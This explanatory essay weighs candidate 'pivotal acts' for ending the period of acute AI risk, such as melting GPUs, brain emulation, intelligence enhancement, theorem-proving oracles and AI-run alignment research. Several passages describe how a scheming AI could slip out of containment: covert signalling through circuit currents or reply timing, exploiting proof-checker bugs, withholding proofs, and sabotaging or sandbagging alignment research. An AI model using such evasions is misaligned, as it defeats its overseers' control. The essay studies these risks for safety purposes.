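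A critic commenting on Arbital's entry doubted that anyone would build an AI that avoids modelling minds, because it would give up so much usefulness for safety. The enormous effort companies have put into systems that talk and write code in the last few years bears this out. The critic also doubted that the restriction would help much, arguing that if developers can control an AI only until it starts thinking about people, something is probably deeply wrong with it and will cause trouble in another way. This objection is harder to assess, because nobody has built a powerful AI with this restriction.

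### When the weakest task is the wrong choice

Choosing the task with the least dangerous thinking can leave people exposed to everyone else's AI. A toy model with invented numbers shows the trade-off. Let $m$ be the chance that the AI is misaligned and causes a catastrophe, $s$ the chance that the act is sufficient, and $r$ the chance that rivals cause a catastrophe if it isn't. The total risk is

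$$m + (1-m)(1-s)r.$$

The first term is the danger from the developer's own AI. The second is the danger that this AI behaves safely but the act fails to stop the rivals, and one of them causes the catastrophe. Suppose there are three tasks: A is weak and fairly safe, B is powerful and dangerous, and C is less dangerous than B and more dangerous than A, but nearly as likely as B to stop the rivals.

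| Task | $m$ | $s$ | Total risk if $r = 0.8$ | Total risk if $r = 0.1$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.676 | 0.172 |
| B | 0.40 | 0.90 | 0.448 | 0.406 |
| C | 0.20 | 0.85 | 0.296 | 0.212 |

For A with dangerous rivals, the sum is $0.10 + 0.90 \times 0.80 \times 0.8 = 0.676$. Rivals account for 0.576 of that, so making A's AI perfectly safe would barely help. A is the best of the three only when rivals are not very dangerous (here, $r$ below about 0.17).

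Even then, A isn't the best choice if the developer also has the option of doing nothing. Doing nothing has a total risk of $r$, so at $r = 0.1$ it is less risky than all three tasks. It remains the best option until $r$ reaches about 0.23, and above that C is best, so with these numbers a developer should never choose A, whatever the danger from rivals.

The minimality principle would also rule out A, since it applies only to acts that are enough to end the acute risk period. It would then rank C above B because C has a lower $m$, which agrees with the model. But the principle treats "enough" as yes-or-no, while developers would only have a probability that an act is enough. If C had a 50% chance of being enough instead of 85%, its total risk at $r = 0.8$ would rise to 0.52, and B would be the better choice despite its higher $m$.

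If any AI system capable enough to help already understands people and writes AI code, choosing a modest task may not lower $m$ by much. Tasks would still differ in $s$, so developers would have more reason to choose one that is likely to work.

### Why nobody can rank every task

People can agree on a ranking when one task requires less than another in every respect. A computer-checkable proof requires no experiments and no human reader, so it easily ranks below a science project that needs both. Nanosystems and alignment research are harder to compare. An AI that builds nanosystems has to act correctly in the physical world, possibly on the first try, while one that does alignment research has to understand minds and write AI code. Which is more dangerous depends on how much each requirement adds to the danger, and Ngo and Yudkowsky didn't settle that.

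A single number such as $m$ would avoid the problem if anyone could measure it. Developers can't find it by running a dangerous AI many times and counting the catastrophes, and tests on weaker systems may miss problems that only appear in stronger ones. Even for existing systems, people have to guess. In April 2026, Redwood Research gave perhaps a 0.5% chance that the best AI inside the companies was scheming against its developer in a moderately coherent way, and expected that chance to be several times higher by the end of the year. It gave about an 8% chance of incidents in which some copy of a leading model seriously pursues a strongly misaligned goal. Neither figure is an estimate of $m$ for the far more capable AI that a pivotal act would require.

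Rough estimates can still rule out some tasks. With B's numbers fixed, C has the lower total risk at every value of $r$ as long as C's $m$ is below about 0.36. Developers who were unsure whether C's $m$ was 0.1 or 0.3 could therefore drop B without knowing how dangerous their rivals were, but they couldn't do so if they thought C's $m$ might be 0.5.

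## Weighing candidates that would produce a new physical technology

In the best-known candidates, an AGI would invent something physical, such as machines that destroy computer chips, a way to run human minds on computers, or a treatment that makes people more intelligent. For each one, developers need to know whether it would end the acute risk period and what kind of thinking the AI would have to do. They also need to know whether people could do it without AGI, because then nobody would have to risk building one for that purpose.

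### Melting all GPUs

In Yudkowsky's GPU-melting example, self-replicating nanosystems would spread through the open air and find every GPU on Earth. He has said that this is a mild overestimate of the power an act needs, and that if it weren't, it would be the minimal task and he could no longer deny proposing it.

Yudkowsky has a political reason for using an example that he would never carry out. He thinks every known pivotal act lies outside the Overton window, the range of ideas that people can respectably advocate. When someone is outraged at the thought of melting GPUs, he can answer that he doesn't intend to do it and explain why.

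The act would be enough for a while, even against developers who had already downloaded a dangerous open-weight model, since they would have nothing to run it on. But factories could make new GPUs, and developers could switch to other kinds of chip. If the nanosystems destroyed the existing GPUs and then stopped, the protection would last only as long as the rebuilding took. To protect for longer, they would have to stay in place and keep destroying chips, while sparing any that the leader needed for its own safety work.

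The leader would also have to keep control of the AGI afterwards. One reader told Yudkowsky that unless a major government backed the team, the nearest authority would arrest its members and force them to use the AGI for other goals. Yudkowsky replied that a team with nanosystems able to melt every GPU could probably melt other things too, or credibly threaten to. That might protect the team, but it would also give a few people a weapon against everyone else.

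Yudkowsky admitted he couldn't see a realistic way into this position even if someone solved alignment. He didn't expect the owners of the big AI companies, or their governments, to knowingly go along with any pivotal act. At most, he could picture Demis Hassabis, who heads Google DeepMind, forming an isolated team or making an emergency pact with Singapore. The reader doubted that a small country could keep the AGI when much stronger governments wanted it.

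Yudkowsky's own objection to the act is that it would be needlessly hard to align. The nanosystems would have to work all over the Earth's surface, in conditions that no laboratory could fully reproduce. They would have to survey the whole planet and recognise GPUs while avoiding bacteria and leaving people and vital infrastructure unharmed. The developers would have to get each of these requirements right, probably on the first attempt.

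A variant raised on the forum LessWrong would destroy only dangerous AIs and leave other computers alone. It would do less damage but require more dangerous thinking, because a machine can recognise a GPU by its physical structure, whereas deciding whether a program is a dangerous AGI requires an understanding of AI minds. A commenter added that self-replicating machines might mutate and start consuming other things. The same commenter guessed that building ones able to compete with living things for energy would take at least six months after AGI, which would use up a six-month lead.

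People can't do any of this today. They know how to destroy a chip, but they can't reach every chip against the owners' wishes.

Yudkowsky told Ngo that he had in mind a different act that was easier to align but outside the Overton window. He has not published it, so other researchers can't check whether it would be enough or whether it demands less of the AI. Until they can, his statement that an easier act exists shouldn't count for much.

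### What inventing nanotechnology would demand

Melting GPUs and Arbital's plan for emulating human researchers both require nanosystems. When someone asked how anybody knows that the technology for a pivotal act can be designed without thinking about minds, Yudkowsky replied that he is confident nanosystems are physically possible. Living cells already contain molecular machinery, and he thinks engineers could build a version with much stronger chemical bonds, which would be to bacteria as aeroplanes are to birds. His reply only partly answers the question, because a physically possible machine could still be beyond any designer who isn't also good at understanding people.

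In a later conversation in 2021, Ngo and Yudkowsky discussed what such a designer would need. They tried to work out how far AI could get by shallow thinking, meaning learning an enormous number of simple patterns and searching through possibilities very quickly. Deep thinking involves forming new concepts and working out which questions to ask.

Yudkowsky and Ngo used AlphaFold, a system that predicts protein structures, as their main comparison. Yudkowsky expected a finished science of nanotechnology to look like Eric Drexler's book *Nanosystems* with its mistakes corrected, and to contain equations or other abstract concepts that nobody has yet. Ngo concluded that a system like AlphaFold would do only a very small part of the work of developing this science. Yudkowsky agreed, and said that AlphaFold could not invent or use such concepts.

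Ngo had also suggested that people could build early engines without relying much on deep principles. Yudkowsky answered that steam engines didn't work until engineers understood heat mathematically. The history supports Ngo more than Yudkowsky allowed. Thomas Newcomen's engines pumped water out of mines from 1712, more than a century before thermodynamics, although James Watt's much better engine did draw on careful measurements of heat. Tinkering produced a crude engine, but a crude engine can fail many times without harming anyone outside the mine, which might not be true of self-replicating nanosystems.

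Ngo still expected people to find clever ways of combining narrow systems. If a system for designing molecular machines lacked simulated examples to learn from, people could train another narrow system to help supply them. Yudkowsky replied that real tests are expensive and accurate simulations far more so, and that if there is too little data to train the design system, there is also too little to train another system to generate realistic data for it.

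When Ngo asked which mental steps the work would require, Yudkowsky listed a few that he thought were too general to help AI developers. The AI would have to discard generalisations that had guided its earlier answers, find new ways to represent a problem, and plan how to answer questions that nobody had asked before. It would have to do this in fields where it couldn't practise on a billion examples. He saw no reason why a system this powerful would fail to notice itself or the existence of humans.

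Yudkowsky didn't rule out being wrong. AI had already surprised him by doing some things with shallower thinking than he expected, and he could imagine a system that did science by thinking 10,000 shallow thoughts a minute instead of one deep thought an hour. Ngo found Yudkowsky's position more compelling after going through the steps, but the difficulty of nanotechnology also made him expect AGI to take longer, which would leave more time to do useful things with narrow AI.

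Ngo predicted that shallow methods would work on mathematics, as they had on the board game Go. AI has since become extremely good at mathematics. This supports his view of the order of events, but it doesn't show that the thinking is shallow, and much of the progress has come from general language models. Mathematics also lets an AI check its attempts easily and try again, which Yudkowsky said nanotechnology doesn't allow.

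If shallow methods are enough, both GPU-melting and brain-scanning machines would be less dangerous to attempt, because developers could design them using a specialised AI that knows little about people.

### Running researchers as brain emulations

Arbital's plan to run fifty researchers at 10,000 times normal speed would give each of them about 27 years to work on alignment for each day that passes in the outside world. The operators would tell an AI that can build with molecular nanotechnology, but doesn't model human minds in great detail, to make a device that scans human brains and runs them with as little error as possible.

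Each researcher would become a whole brain emulation, a program that works in the same way as their brain. *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons et al., 2025) distinguishes this from a simulation, which only has to produce the same outputs. A language model trained on somebody's diary might imitate the writer very well, but if asked about a childhood memory that the diary doesn't mention, it would probably make one up. An emulation would either have the memory or report that it didn't. Alignment researchers would need to be emulations rather than simulations, since their job would be to think of things that nobody has written down.

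The plan doesn't stop any rival directly, so even if the researchers solved alignment in time, somebody would still have to use the solution to protect the world. Speed would also help less with research that depends on experiments, because at 10,000 times normal speed, a one-day training run would feel to the researchers like a 27-year wait.

Rob Bensinger has defended a version that would do more about rivals, in which thousands of copies of the best thinkers could monitor AGI projects around the world and intervene locally before anything dangerous happened. He prefers this to destroying property on a massive scale because it is more targeted. The copies would still have great power over everyone else. *A case that whole brain emulation research is net harmful* grants that an emulated person would in a sense be an aligned or mostly aligned AGI, but warns that someone with fast, self-modified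 thinking would be very powerful and disconnected from humanity.

Nobody is close to emulating a person. Google Research's *A connectomics milestone* describes the largest brain map by number of neurons, which covers the central nervous system of a male fruit fly and has over 166,000 neurons and 125 million connections. Reconstructing it took the equivalent of 44 years of human labour, according to MRC LMB's *First complete connectome of male fly central nervous system*. A human brain has about 86 billion neurons, roughly half a million times as many as the fly map.

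Mapping brains is getting much cheaper. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that the original map of the roundworm *C. elegans* cost $16,500 per neuron, while recent work on zebrafish larvae cost about $100 per neuron. *State of Brain Emulation 2025 at a glance* (2025) projects a cost of about $1 per neuron by 2030. Mapping a human brain would cost $8.6 trillion at the zebrafish price and $86 billion at the projected price. Both figures are probably too low because mammalian neurons are larger and harder to trace.

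Schons's *Building Brains on a Computer* cites a 2023 estimate by the Wellcome Trust, a British research charity, for a mouse brain, which has about 70 million neurons. Imaging the brain would cost $200–300 million, and paying people to correct the automated tracing would cost another $7–21 billion. AI could remove most of the correction cost, which makes the total look less forbidding than it did in 2023.

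An emulation needs more than a wiring diagram, because it also has to reproduce how each neuron responds to signals and how its connections change as the animal learns. Zanichelli and colleagues found that nobody has recorded individual spikes from more than 90% of the neurons in any animal at once, so researchers have little to check their models against. They estimate that fewer than 500 people in the world work directly on brain emulation. Even modest grants matter in a field this small. The Transmitter's *Multisite connectome teams lose federal funding as result of Harvard cuts* reports that the Trump administration cancelled two grants, together worth more than $4 million, for mapping more of the mouse brain.

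In March 2026, the company Eon Systems attracted a lot of attention with a virtual fly that walks towards food, stops to clean itself and eats. The company's *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (2026) explains that the fly's brain is a simplified model of about 140,000 neurons. A small number of the model's outputs steer separate programs trained to imitate a fly's movements. The company acknowledges that learning, hormonal changes and internal states such as hunger are largely missing.

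Biologists soon showed that lifelike walking is poor evidence that anyone has copied a fly's brain. Bing Wen Brunton's team at the University of Washington connected a roundworm's wiring to a virtual fly's body and trained the combination to walk, according to The Transmitter's *‘Digital sphinx’ raises questions about connectome models*. Philip Shiu, Eon's head of engineering, agreed that the virtual fly was not a full copy.

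People could probably emulate a human brain without AGI, but it would take decades. *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition*, a 2026 assessment, quotes Schons's guess that a convincing human emulation might arrive by the late 2040s at a cost of tens of billions of dollars. Schons assumes that researchers first succeed with a brain of under a million neurons, and says the human case could easily take 20 to 50 years longer.

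AGI would shorten the wait, but some of the steps are physical. Technicians would have to grow neurons to learn how they behave, test the whole process on mice, and then slice and scan a human brain, which destroys it. The assessment estimates that this would take about six months if nearly everything works the first time, and more realistically over a year. Its author calculated many of these figures roughly, with help from the AI model Claude. The author also doubts that a superintelligence could find a fundamentally better way to scan, but did not look hard for one. Arbital's plan relies on there being one, since it assumes molecular nanotechnology from the start.

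The two accounts also differ greatly on speed. *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition* puts the limit on current hardware at about five times normal speed. The program has to update every neuron once per 0.1 milliseconds of brain time, and all the chips have to finish before the next update, so at $N$ times normal speed they have $100/N$ microseconds for each update.

| Speed | Time for each update | Working time gained in one day | Working time gained in six months |
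|---|---|---|---|
| 1× | 100 microseconds | 1 day | 6 months |
| 5× | 20 microseconds | 5 days | 2.5 years |
| 100× | 1 microsecond | 100 days | 50 years |
| 10,000× | 0.01 microseconds | 27 years | 5,000 years |

Each chip takes about 11 microseconds to update its neurons, so a speed of 5× is feasible but 10× is too fast. At 10,000×, light would travel only three metres between updates, too short a distance to coordinate a building full of chips. An AI with nanotechnology might build something far more compact, but the plan would then depend on nanotechnology again.

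Each emulation would need the equivalent of 10,000 to 40,000 H100s, a common type of AI chip. If 20,000 is typical, Arbital's fifty researchers would need the equivalent of a million H100s and cost about $2 million an hour, which a very rich company could afford. A thousand of Bensinger's copies would need the equivalent of 20 million, about half of the world's estimated AI computing power at the end of 2026.

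Suppose, as before, that the leader is six months ahead and ordinary researchers need five years to finish the safety work. If the emulations take a year to build and run at five times normal speed, the work takes another year, and the leader is a year and a half short. At 10,000× the work is almost instantaneous, but the year of construction still leaves the leader six months short. To finish in time, the leader would have to build the emulations much faster or hold rivals back by some other act. According to the assessment, emulations would be useful mainly under a global moratorium on AI development.

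The plan looks fairly good in terms of the thinking it demands. The AI would have to understand brains as tissue, including how neurons respond and change, but would not have to know what anybody believes or wants. The plan, as described on Arbital, also requires the AI to work without simulating whole human brains as test cases, which avoids creating and deleting people. A commenter on a related discussion doubted that this makes the AI much safer, because a system that good at neuroscience would have to be quite general.

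The restriction on test cases also makes the finished emulations harder to trust. Tests on mice can reveal gross errors, but they can't show whether a researcher's judgment has survived. Most emulation work so far leaves out learning, and an emulated person who couldn't form new memories might behave plausibly for a few minutes but couldn't do 27 years of research. Smaller errors matter too, since drugs and lack of sleep can change how people think and feel. The first person emulated might be, in the assessment's words, "effectively drunk or insane", and the operators might not notice straight away.

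### Enhancing human intelligence

An AI could instead help make living people more intelligent, so that they can solve alignment themselves. It might learn from biological data how genes and brain chemistry affect mental ability. Doctors could then use its findings to treat adults or alter embryos. Yudkowsky told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that alignment would not be solved within a few years, and that he hoped for something like human intelligence enhancement.

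Using biological changes to improve people's performance would probably demand less dangerous thinking than the other candidates. The AI would have to find out which changes work, but it wouldn't need to predict what the enhanced people would think or control machines in the open world. Researchers could test one treatment at a time and stop if it went wrong. A mistake could do terrible harm to the people they treated, but it wouldn't threaten everyone, so researchers would have more than one try.

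People might also manage it without AGI, since it extends ordinary genetics and medicine. A weaker AI that speeds up biological research could be enough, in which case nobody would have to build anything capable of destroying the world.

The difficulty is time. A child born from an altered embryo would need around 20 years to grow up and learn the field. Treating adults would be quicker, but doctors would have to change brains that have already developed, and would need years to find a treatment, test it and see whether its effects lasted.

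Let $E$ be the number of years before enhanced researchers can start and $W_E$ the number of years they then need. With the leader's lead $L$ and the extra time $B$ that some other act buys, enhancement is fast enough only if

$$L + B \ge E + W_E.$$

Suppose enhancement halves the five years of safety work and the lead over rivals is six months. The embryo route would take 22.5 years in all, so another act would have to hold rivals back for 22 years. If adult treatments were ready in five years, the total would be 7.5 years, and the other act would have to hold rivals back for seven. Ordinary researchers would finish in five years and need a delay of only 4.5. On these numbers, waiting for enhanced researchers means holding rivals back for longer.

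Enhancement makes sense if ordinary researchers would need much longer than that, or would never succeed. If they would need 50 years and enhanced people would need ten, enhancement would save about 20 years even by the embryo route. This is closer to Yudkowsky's view of the problem, and it is why people who favour enhancement usually want to halt AI development first. The halt would then be the act that ends the acute risk period, and it would have to last for decades.

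## Weighing candidates that would produce only proofs, research or advice

Developers could keep an AGI away from physical technology and ask it only for information, such as a proof, a research paper or a recommendation. People would then decide what to do with the answer, which protects them only if they can tell a good answer from a harmful one. A mathematical proof is the easiest kind of answer to check, because a fairly simple program can go through every step.

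### An oracle that only proves theorems

In a dialogue on Arbital, two characters, Alice and Bob, try to find the safest version of this idea. Alice proposes an AI that only answers questions, which AI researchers call an oracle, and Bob looks for ways a hostile superintelligence could get round her precautions. If she seals the AI in a chamber on the Moon with only a radio link, it might alter the signal by controlling the currents in its own circuits. If she hides its hardware from it and never mentions humans, it may still work out a good deal from its own code. Even if each answer is only a few bits long, the AI can send a message by varying how long it takes to reply, unless she fixes the timing too.

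Alice ends up with the Zermelo-Fraenkel provability oracle, named after the standard axioms of set theory. People choose a theorem in advance, and the AI sends a proof, which nobody ever reads, straight to a checking program. The program outputs 1 if the proof is valid and 0 if it isn't, and thermite then destroys the program.

Bob agrees that this might work. If the checker is sound, the AI can't get an unprovable statement accepted, so its honesty hardly matters. It could still withhold a proof on purpose, because a 0 shows only that no valid proof arrived. If people submit $n$ theorems that the AI can prove, it can choose any of $2^n$ patterns of ones and zeros, or about a thousand for ten theorems. But every theorem marked 1 would be true, and people would have picked the theorems, so the AI would have very little room to manipulate anyone.

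Bob complains that the oracle is now useless. Alice suggests asking whether the Riemann hypothesis is provable, and Bob asks how that would save the world. She then says the oracle could push mathematics two hundred years ahead. Bob replies that MIRI hardly ever knows exactly which theorem it wants to prove. He guesses that the oracle would have put some fields of mathematics decades ahead but MIRI's own work only a week or a month ahead, because most of that work is thinking up the theorems.

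Alice's last idea is to let the AI suggest theorems as well, perhaps along with the outline of a new framework for building AI. Bob finds this much more worrying because people would build their next AI on the framework, which could contain a trap that no theorem covered, even if all the proofs were valid.

Yudkowsky told Ngo in 2021 that if an AI could perform a pivotal act just by proving theorems, without having to explain them to people, that line of research would "immediately trump everything else". He added that he wouldn't know how to build such an AI without killing everybody. The two also discussed an imaginary case in which aliens promise an aligned superintelligence in return for a machine-readable proof of the ABC conjecture, a hard problem in number theory. Yudkowsky thought people might then survive by building a shallow mind that had memorised an enormous number of proof patterns.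 The proof would not make the world any safer without the aliens' offer.

People would most like a proof that a particular AI is safe. Stating that theorem would require mathematical definitions of the AI, the world it acts on and what counts as a catastrophe. Stating a theorem correctly is hard even in ordinary mathematics. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog about the proof-checking language Lean, gives a two-line version of Fermat's Last Theorem that looks right but is false, because Lean counts zero as a natural number and $0^3 + 0^3 = 0^3$. One attempt to state the Hodge conjecture, a famous problem in geometry, takes more than 10,000 lines of code on top of Lean's main library. A definition of catastrophe would be far harder to get right, and a mistake in it would give people a valid proof of the wrong statement.

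A more modest task for a prover would be to show that a piece of software has no security holes of a specified kind. That would strengthen the defence against AI hackers, but a hostile AI could still get in by manipulating the software's users, or attack by means that don't involve computers.

### The mathematics of 2026

Alice's oracle would have been far better at mathematics than any AI of its day. AI can now do much of what she imagined. On 6 October 2026, OpenAI published 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model. According to TechSpot's *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model* (2026), the company had given the model about 4,000 problems, and the results fell into 372 groups. OpenAI also proved the Unique Games Conjecture, which implies that many optimisation problems are hard even to solve approximately.

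On 20 November, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with Claude. He published it as 17 million lines of Lean code, which is probably more than humans have ever written, according to *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (Williams, 2026).

Volunteers verified the proof within a day, though no person could have checked its 17 million lines by reading them. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) describes how they did it. They first confirmed that the code proved the right statement by using two independent tools to compare Alpöge's theorem with a version of the hypothesis that experts had already vetted. Dozens of people then compiled the code and got the same raw proof. Finally, they ran several checking programs on an inert copy of that proof,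 so that any malicious code in the original files couldn't interfere.

That last stage closely resembles Alice's design. Two of the programs are mathematically guaranteed, assuming only set theory, to reject every invalid proof. This guarantee was worth having in 2026, when AI models had become very good at finding bugs in proof checkers and people began to worry that an AI might exploit a bug to avoid doing the real proof (Breitner 2026, *Riemann con leche*). Breitner, who wrote one of the two verified checkers, has not yet seen an AI agent attempt this without being asked to. A superintelligence that wanted to deceive people would have more reason to try, so the safety of Alice's oracle depends on checkers at least as good as these.

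The proofs themselves support Bob's view. Alice's own example of a useful question now has an answer, and everyone who could build a dangerous AI before 20 November still can. This is weaker evidence about theorems in general, because OpenAI's model worked mostly on problems that mathematicians already cared about, which nobody had picked for their effect on AI risk. A theorem that would help may exist, but the difficulty is still thinking of it.

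The results may even have made the situation look more dangerous. *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Yudkowsky as saying that the methods should generalise to making AI "very good at anything you can definitely test", including parts of AI development. Yudkowsky compared the proof to a private company announcing a million tons of uranium enriched to 15%, which is below weapons grade but shows that the process works. Williams thinks Yudkowsky may be right, but that the ability may also not extend far beyond abstract fields such as mathematics and coding. The record so far fits both views because coding, the skill that matters most for building better AI, is both abstract and testable.

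In their later conversation, Ngo and Yudkowsky agreed that mathematics would probably need less deep thinking than science, and Ngo predicted that "math is like go and therefore can be done shallowly". Whether the Riemann proof supports his prediction is still unclear. The mathematician Terence Tao said in March 2026 that a proof of the Riemann hypothesis would almost certainly need a new type of mathematics or a new connection between existing areas. Alpöge writes that he steered the work to the right setting by combining two ideas from a simpler problem, and that Claude then far outpaced him. If Claude supplied new concepts at that stage, its thinking was closer to what Yudkowsky called deep. Mathematicians can judge this better once they understand the proof.

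None of this tests the narrow prover that Yudkowsky described to Ngo, which would understand proofs and little else. OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* credits an "internal frontier model", and Alpöge worked with Claude, a general assistant that can also write persuasive letters and code. Claude models also do more than prove the statements people give them. Earlier in 2026, an Anthropic employee asked a research version of Claude to attempt the Riemann hypothesis. It failed, but while trying, it raised the share of the zeta function's zeros known to satisfy the hypothesis from at least 41.6% to at least 67.2%. An AI that finds its own intermediate goals is more useful than Alice's oracle, but also closer to the version that worried Bob.

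Developers could put a general model inside Alice's box and take only ones and zeros from it. Safety would then depend entirely on the box, because the system inside would already know a lot about people and computers.

### Having AI do the alignment research

AI companies have mostly pursued a broader task, in which AI does alignment research and helps decide what to investigate. Jan Leike, who then led alignment work at OpenAI, made the case for it in *A minimal viable product for alignment* (2022). A minimal viable product is the simplest version of a product that customers can use. Leike's version for alignment is an AI just capable and trustworthy enough to speed up alignment research. Humans would need to align only one system of roughly their own ability, which would help them align a stronger one, and so on, instead of finding a method that works for every future AI.

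Leike also looks for the least capable system that would be enough, but he thinks much less capability is needed than Yudkowsky does. His main reason is that judging an idea is usually easier than having it. Many people can follow a proof they could never have discovered, and he expects that researchers can recognise good alignment work they couldn't have produced.

OpenAI adopted the plan in July 2023. It set up a Superalignment team under Leike and co-founder Ilya Sutskever, promised the team 20% of the computing power it had secured by then, and gave it four years to solve the main technical problems of aligning a superintelligence. The team wanted to build an automated alignment researcher of about human level and then run it on a very large scale. To test its methods, it planned to train deliberately misaligned models and see whether its tests detected them.

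In December 2023 the team published *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, a study of how people might supervise an AI that is more capable than they are. The researchers used a weak model in place of the human supervisor. They had it label examples, with some mistakes, and then trained a much stronger model on those labels. If $P_w$ is the weak model's score, $P_s$ the score of the strong model when it learns from correct labels, and $P_{ws}$ its score when it learns from the weak model's labels, the share of the gap that the strong model recovers is

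$$\frac{P_{ws} - P_w}{P_s - P_w}.$$

In a made-up example, a weak model scores 60%, and a strong model scores 90% when trained on correct labels and 81% when trained on the weak model's labels. The strong model trained on the weak model's labels has recovered 21 of the 30 points, or 70% of the gap.

GPT-4 performed close to the level of GPT-3.5 on language tasks when it was trained on labels from a model at the level of GPT-2, but only when the training also encouraged it to favor its own confident answers over conflicting labels. It recovered much less of the gap between its supervisor's performance and its own full ability when predicting which chatbot answers people prefer. That is discouraging, because judging research is more like judging chatbot answers than like answering a question with a known solution. The experiment also didn't test for deception, since the weak model made honest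 mistakes and the strong model had no incentive to exploit them.

The Superalignment team lasted less than a year. Sutskever and Leike left OpenAI in May 2024, and the company moved the remaining members to other teams. Leike wrote that his team had sometimes struggled to get computing power and that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". He joined Anthropic to continue similar work. The episode shows how easily a company can stop paying for alignment research, though it shows little about whether AI can do that research. A plan that needs several years of steady support is therefore less likely to be enough than its technical merits suggest.

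### Whether the helper arrives in time to help

When Ngo first suggested having an AI solve alignment, Yudkowsky replied that anyone able to align an AI well enough to do that should first perform some other pivotal act, using less advanced alignment methods. He thought that solving alignment would require an AI to think about minds and AI code, which he considered dangerous. He also said the task had little in common with proving the ABC conjecture. He suspected that even the ability to prove theorems could extend to other skills, since humans prove theorems with the same mental machinery they use to chip stone tools and manipulate each other.

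Ngo replied that at some level of intelligence an AI might start pursuing goals in the real world, but he thought this level could be far above human intelligence. In that case, there would be a period when AI could help solve alignment and had no inclination to take over.

Yudkowsky expected the useful period to be short if it existed at all. He said it would be quite weird to spend a long time with AGIs that could hold humanlike conversations and run their own companies but still weren't much good at science. He conceded that the distance from an ordinary mind to Einstein's was a little wider than he used to think, because Go programs had taken a couple of years to get from professional level to beating the world's best players.

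Events since then support Ngo on one point. Models can now do original mathematics at the highest level, and they have done it without taking over the world or needing to. This is the kind of gap he described, at least in one field. It doesn't show that the gap is wide enough for alignment research, which may require abilities that today's models still lack. Anthropic found, for example, that Claude was much worse at choosing research goals than at making code faster.

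The gap also has to last long enough. Suppose, as in the earlier examples, that the safety work would take people $W = 5$ years. If AI can do a share $f$ of that work $s$ times as fast, and people do the rest at the usual speed, the total time is

$$T = W\left(1 - f + \frac{f}{s}\right).$$

| Share that AI can do ($f$) | Total time if AI is 10 times as fast | Total time if AI's part takes no time |
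|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2.75 years | 2.5 years |
| 70% | 1.85 years | 1.5 years |
| 90% | 0.95 years | 0.5 years |

A leader with a six-month lead and a year of delay from some other act has 1.5 years. An AI working at ten times normal speed would have to do at least 78% of the work to finish in that time. Without the extra year, even an AI that worked instantly would have to do 90%. Most of the human share would probably be checking, so the plan depends on how much of the AI's work people can trust without checking it themselves.

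### Checking research that has no proof checker

In *Can we safely automate alignment research?* (2025), the philosopher Joe Carlsmith treats this problem as one of the main ways the plan could fail. He distinguishes empirical alignment research, such as experiments on existing models, from conceptual research, such as arguments about how a future superintelligence would behave. Researchers can repeat experiments, and they have long practice at judging empirical work. But experts often disagree about whether a conceptual argument is any good, even when a person wrote it.

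Carlsmith thinks the plan could still succeed. He suggests automating the empirical work first and using the results to get better at checking the conceptual work. Experiments might show, for instance, how reliably one AI can find the flaws in another's argument, or what a model's internal activity reveals about whether it is being honest. People could then judge conceptual work partly by how the AI produced it.

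When most proposals are wrong, even a small error rate in checking can mean that most of the accepted ones are wrong too. Suppose an AI produces 100 proposed solutions to some part of the alignment problem, of which five would work. Reviewers accept 90% of the good ones and wrongly accept 10% of the bad ones. On average they accept 4.5 good solutions and 9.5 bad ones, so only about a third of the accepted solutions would work. That share would rise if the AI were better at finding good solutions and fall if it were better at making bad ones look good. Ordinary training can encourage the latter by rewarding whatever reviewers approve.

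Yudkowsky is pessimistic about review because he thinks science already has this problem. He told Ngo that universities contain "publication factories" that rearrange scientific sentences into plausible papers that don't add up to real progress. An AI that learned from such papers could pass review without being able to do science. Ngo accepted that this was reasonable but noted that it made the disagreement harder to test, because a well-reviewed paper by an AI would no longer count as evidence against Yudkowsky.

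Mathematics avoids much of this difficulty, and the 2026 results show how much a formal checker contributes. OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts because of a sign error. None of the three came with Lean code, though about 45% of the 722 papers did. Even with Lean code, Xena found that for around 38 of 290 theorems, or about 13%, the code didn't state the paper's main result. For example, one paper claims to prove a 1960 conjecture in ring theory, while its code proves only a corollary. OpenAI never claimed that the code proved more, but a reader who saw that the paper came with checked code could easily have assumed that all of it had been verified.

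A team might ask for an alignment paper with a method that makes AI honest, and receive one with a method that only makes AI pass the team's honesty tests. This is like a formal statement in Lean that doesn't match the intended theorem, but it is harder to catch because there is no agreed formal statement of honesty to check the method against.

Carlsmith also considers a harder case, scheming, in which an AI pretends to be aligned while working towards its own goals. A scheming researcher might hold back its best ideas or slip a flaw into the method for aligning its successor. Developers could compare work from several models, plant problems with known answers among the real ones, and train against any sabotage they catch. These precautions work best for tasks with measurable results. They give less protection on conceptual questions, where an AI might be able to mislead people just by being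 a little less helpful than it could be.

One reply to Yudkowsky is that developers can hand over the problem gradually. They can give AI small pieces of empirical work today, when the models are probably too weak to do lasting harm, and use what they learn before trusting it with more. This seems sensible whatever one thinks of the larger plan. But it is a candidate for ending the acute risk period only if the small pieces eventually produce a method that works on superintelligence, and if the leader then uses that method to stop others from building AI without it.

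### Advice, forecasts and persuasion

Instead of doing research, an AI could tell people what to do. In the Arbital dialogue, Alice proposes asking the oracle which of two policies is better for getting the world out of danger from AI. The answer is only one bit, the same as an answer about a theorem, but no program can check it. Bob objects that a hostile AI could use its answers to steer the world towards a future in which another hostile AI takes over. Alice hopes the oracle couldn't coordinate with an AI that doesn't exist yet, but Bob thinks it could.

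Longer answers carry more risk, and the most useful ones may be no safer than giving the AI direct control. If people ask the oracle how to build a nanosystem that would protect them and then follow its instructions, the oracle has in effect built the nanosystem. Bob therefore asks how much safety the question-and-answer format adds. If an oracle were only 0.01% safer than an AI that acts in the world, that gain wouldn't justify the lower chance of stopping other AIs.

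Lizka Vaintrob and Owen Cotton-Barratt argue in *AI Tools for Existential Security* (2025) that some uses of AI would reduce the danger from the rest. These uses include tools that help people forecast and reason, and tools that help rivals negotiate and verify agreements. Developers can influence which abilities arrive first, for example by collecting training data for the helpful ones. On this view, if AI progress is very fast, even a few months' head start for such tools could matter.

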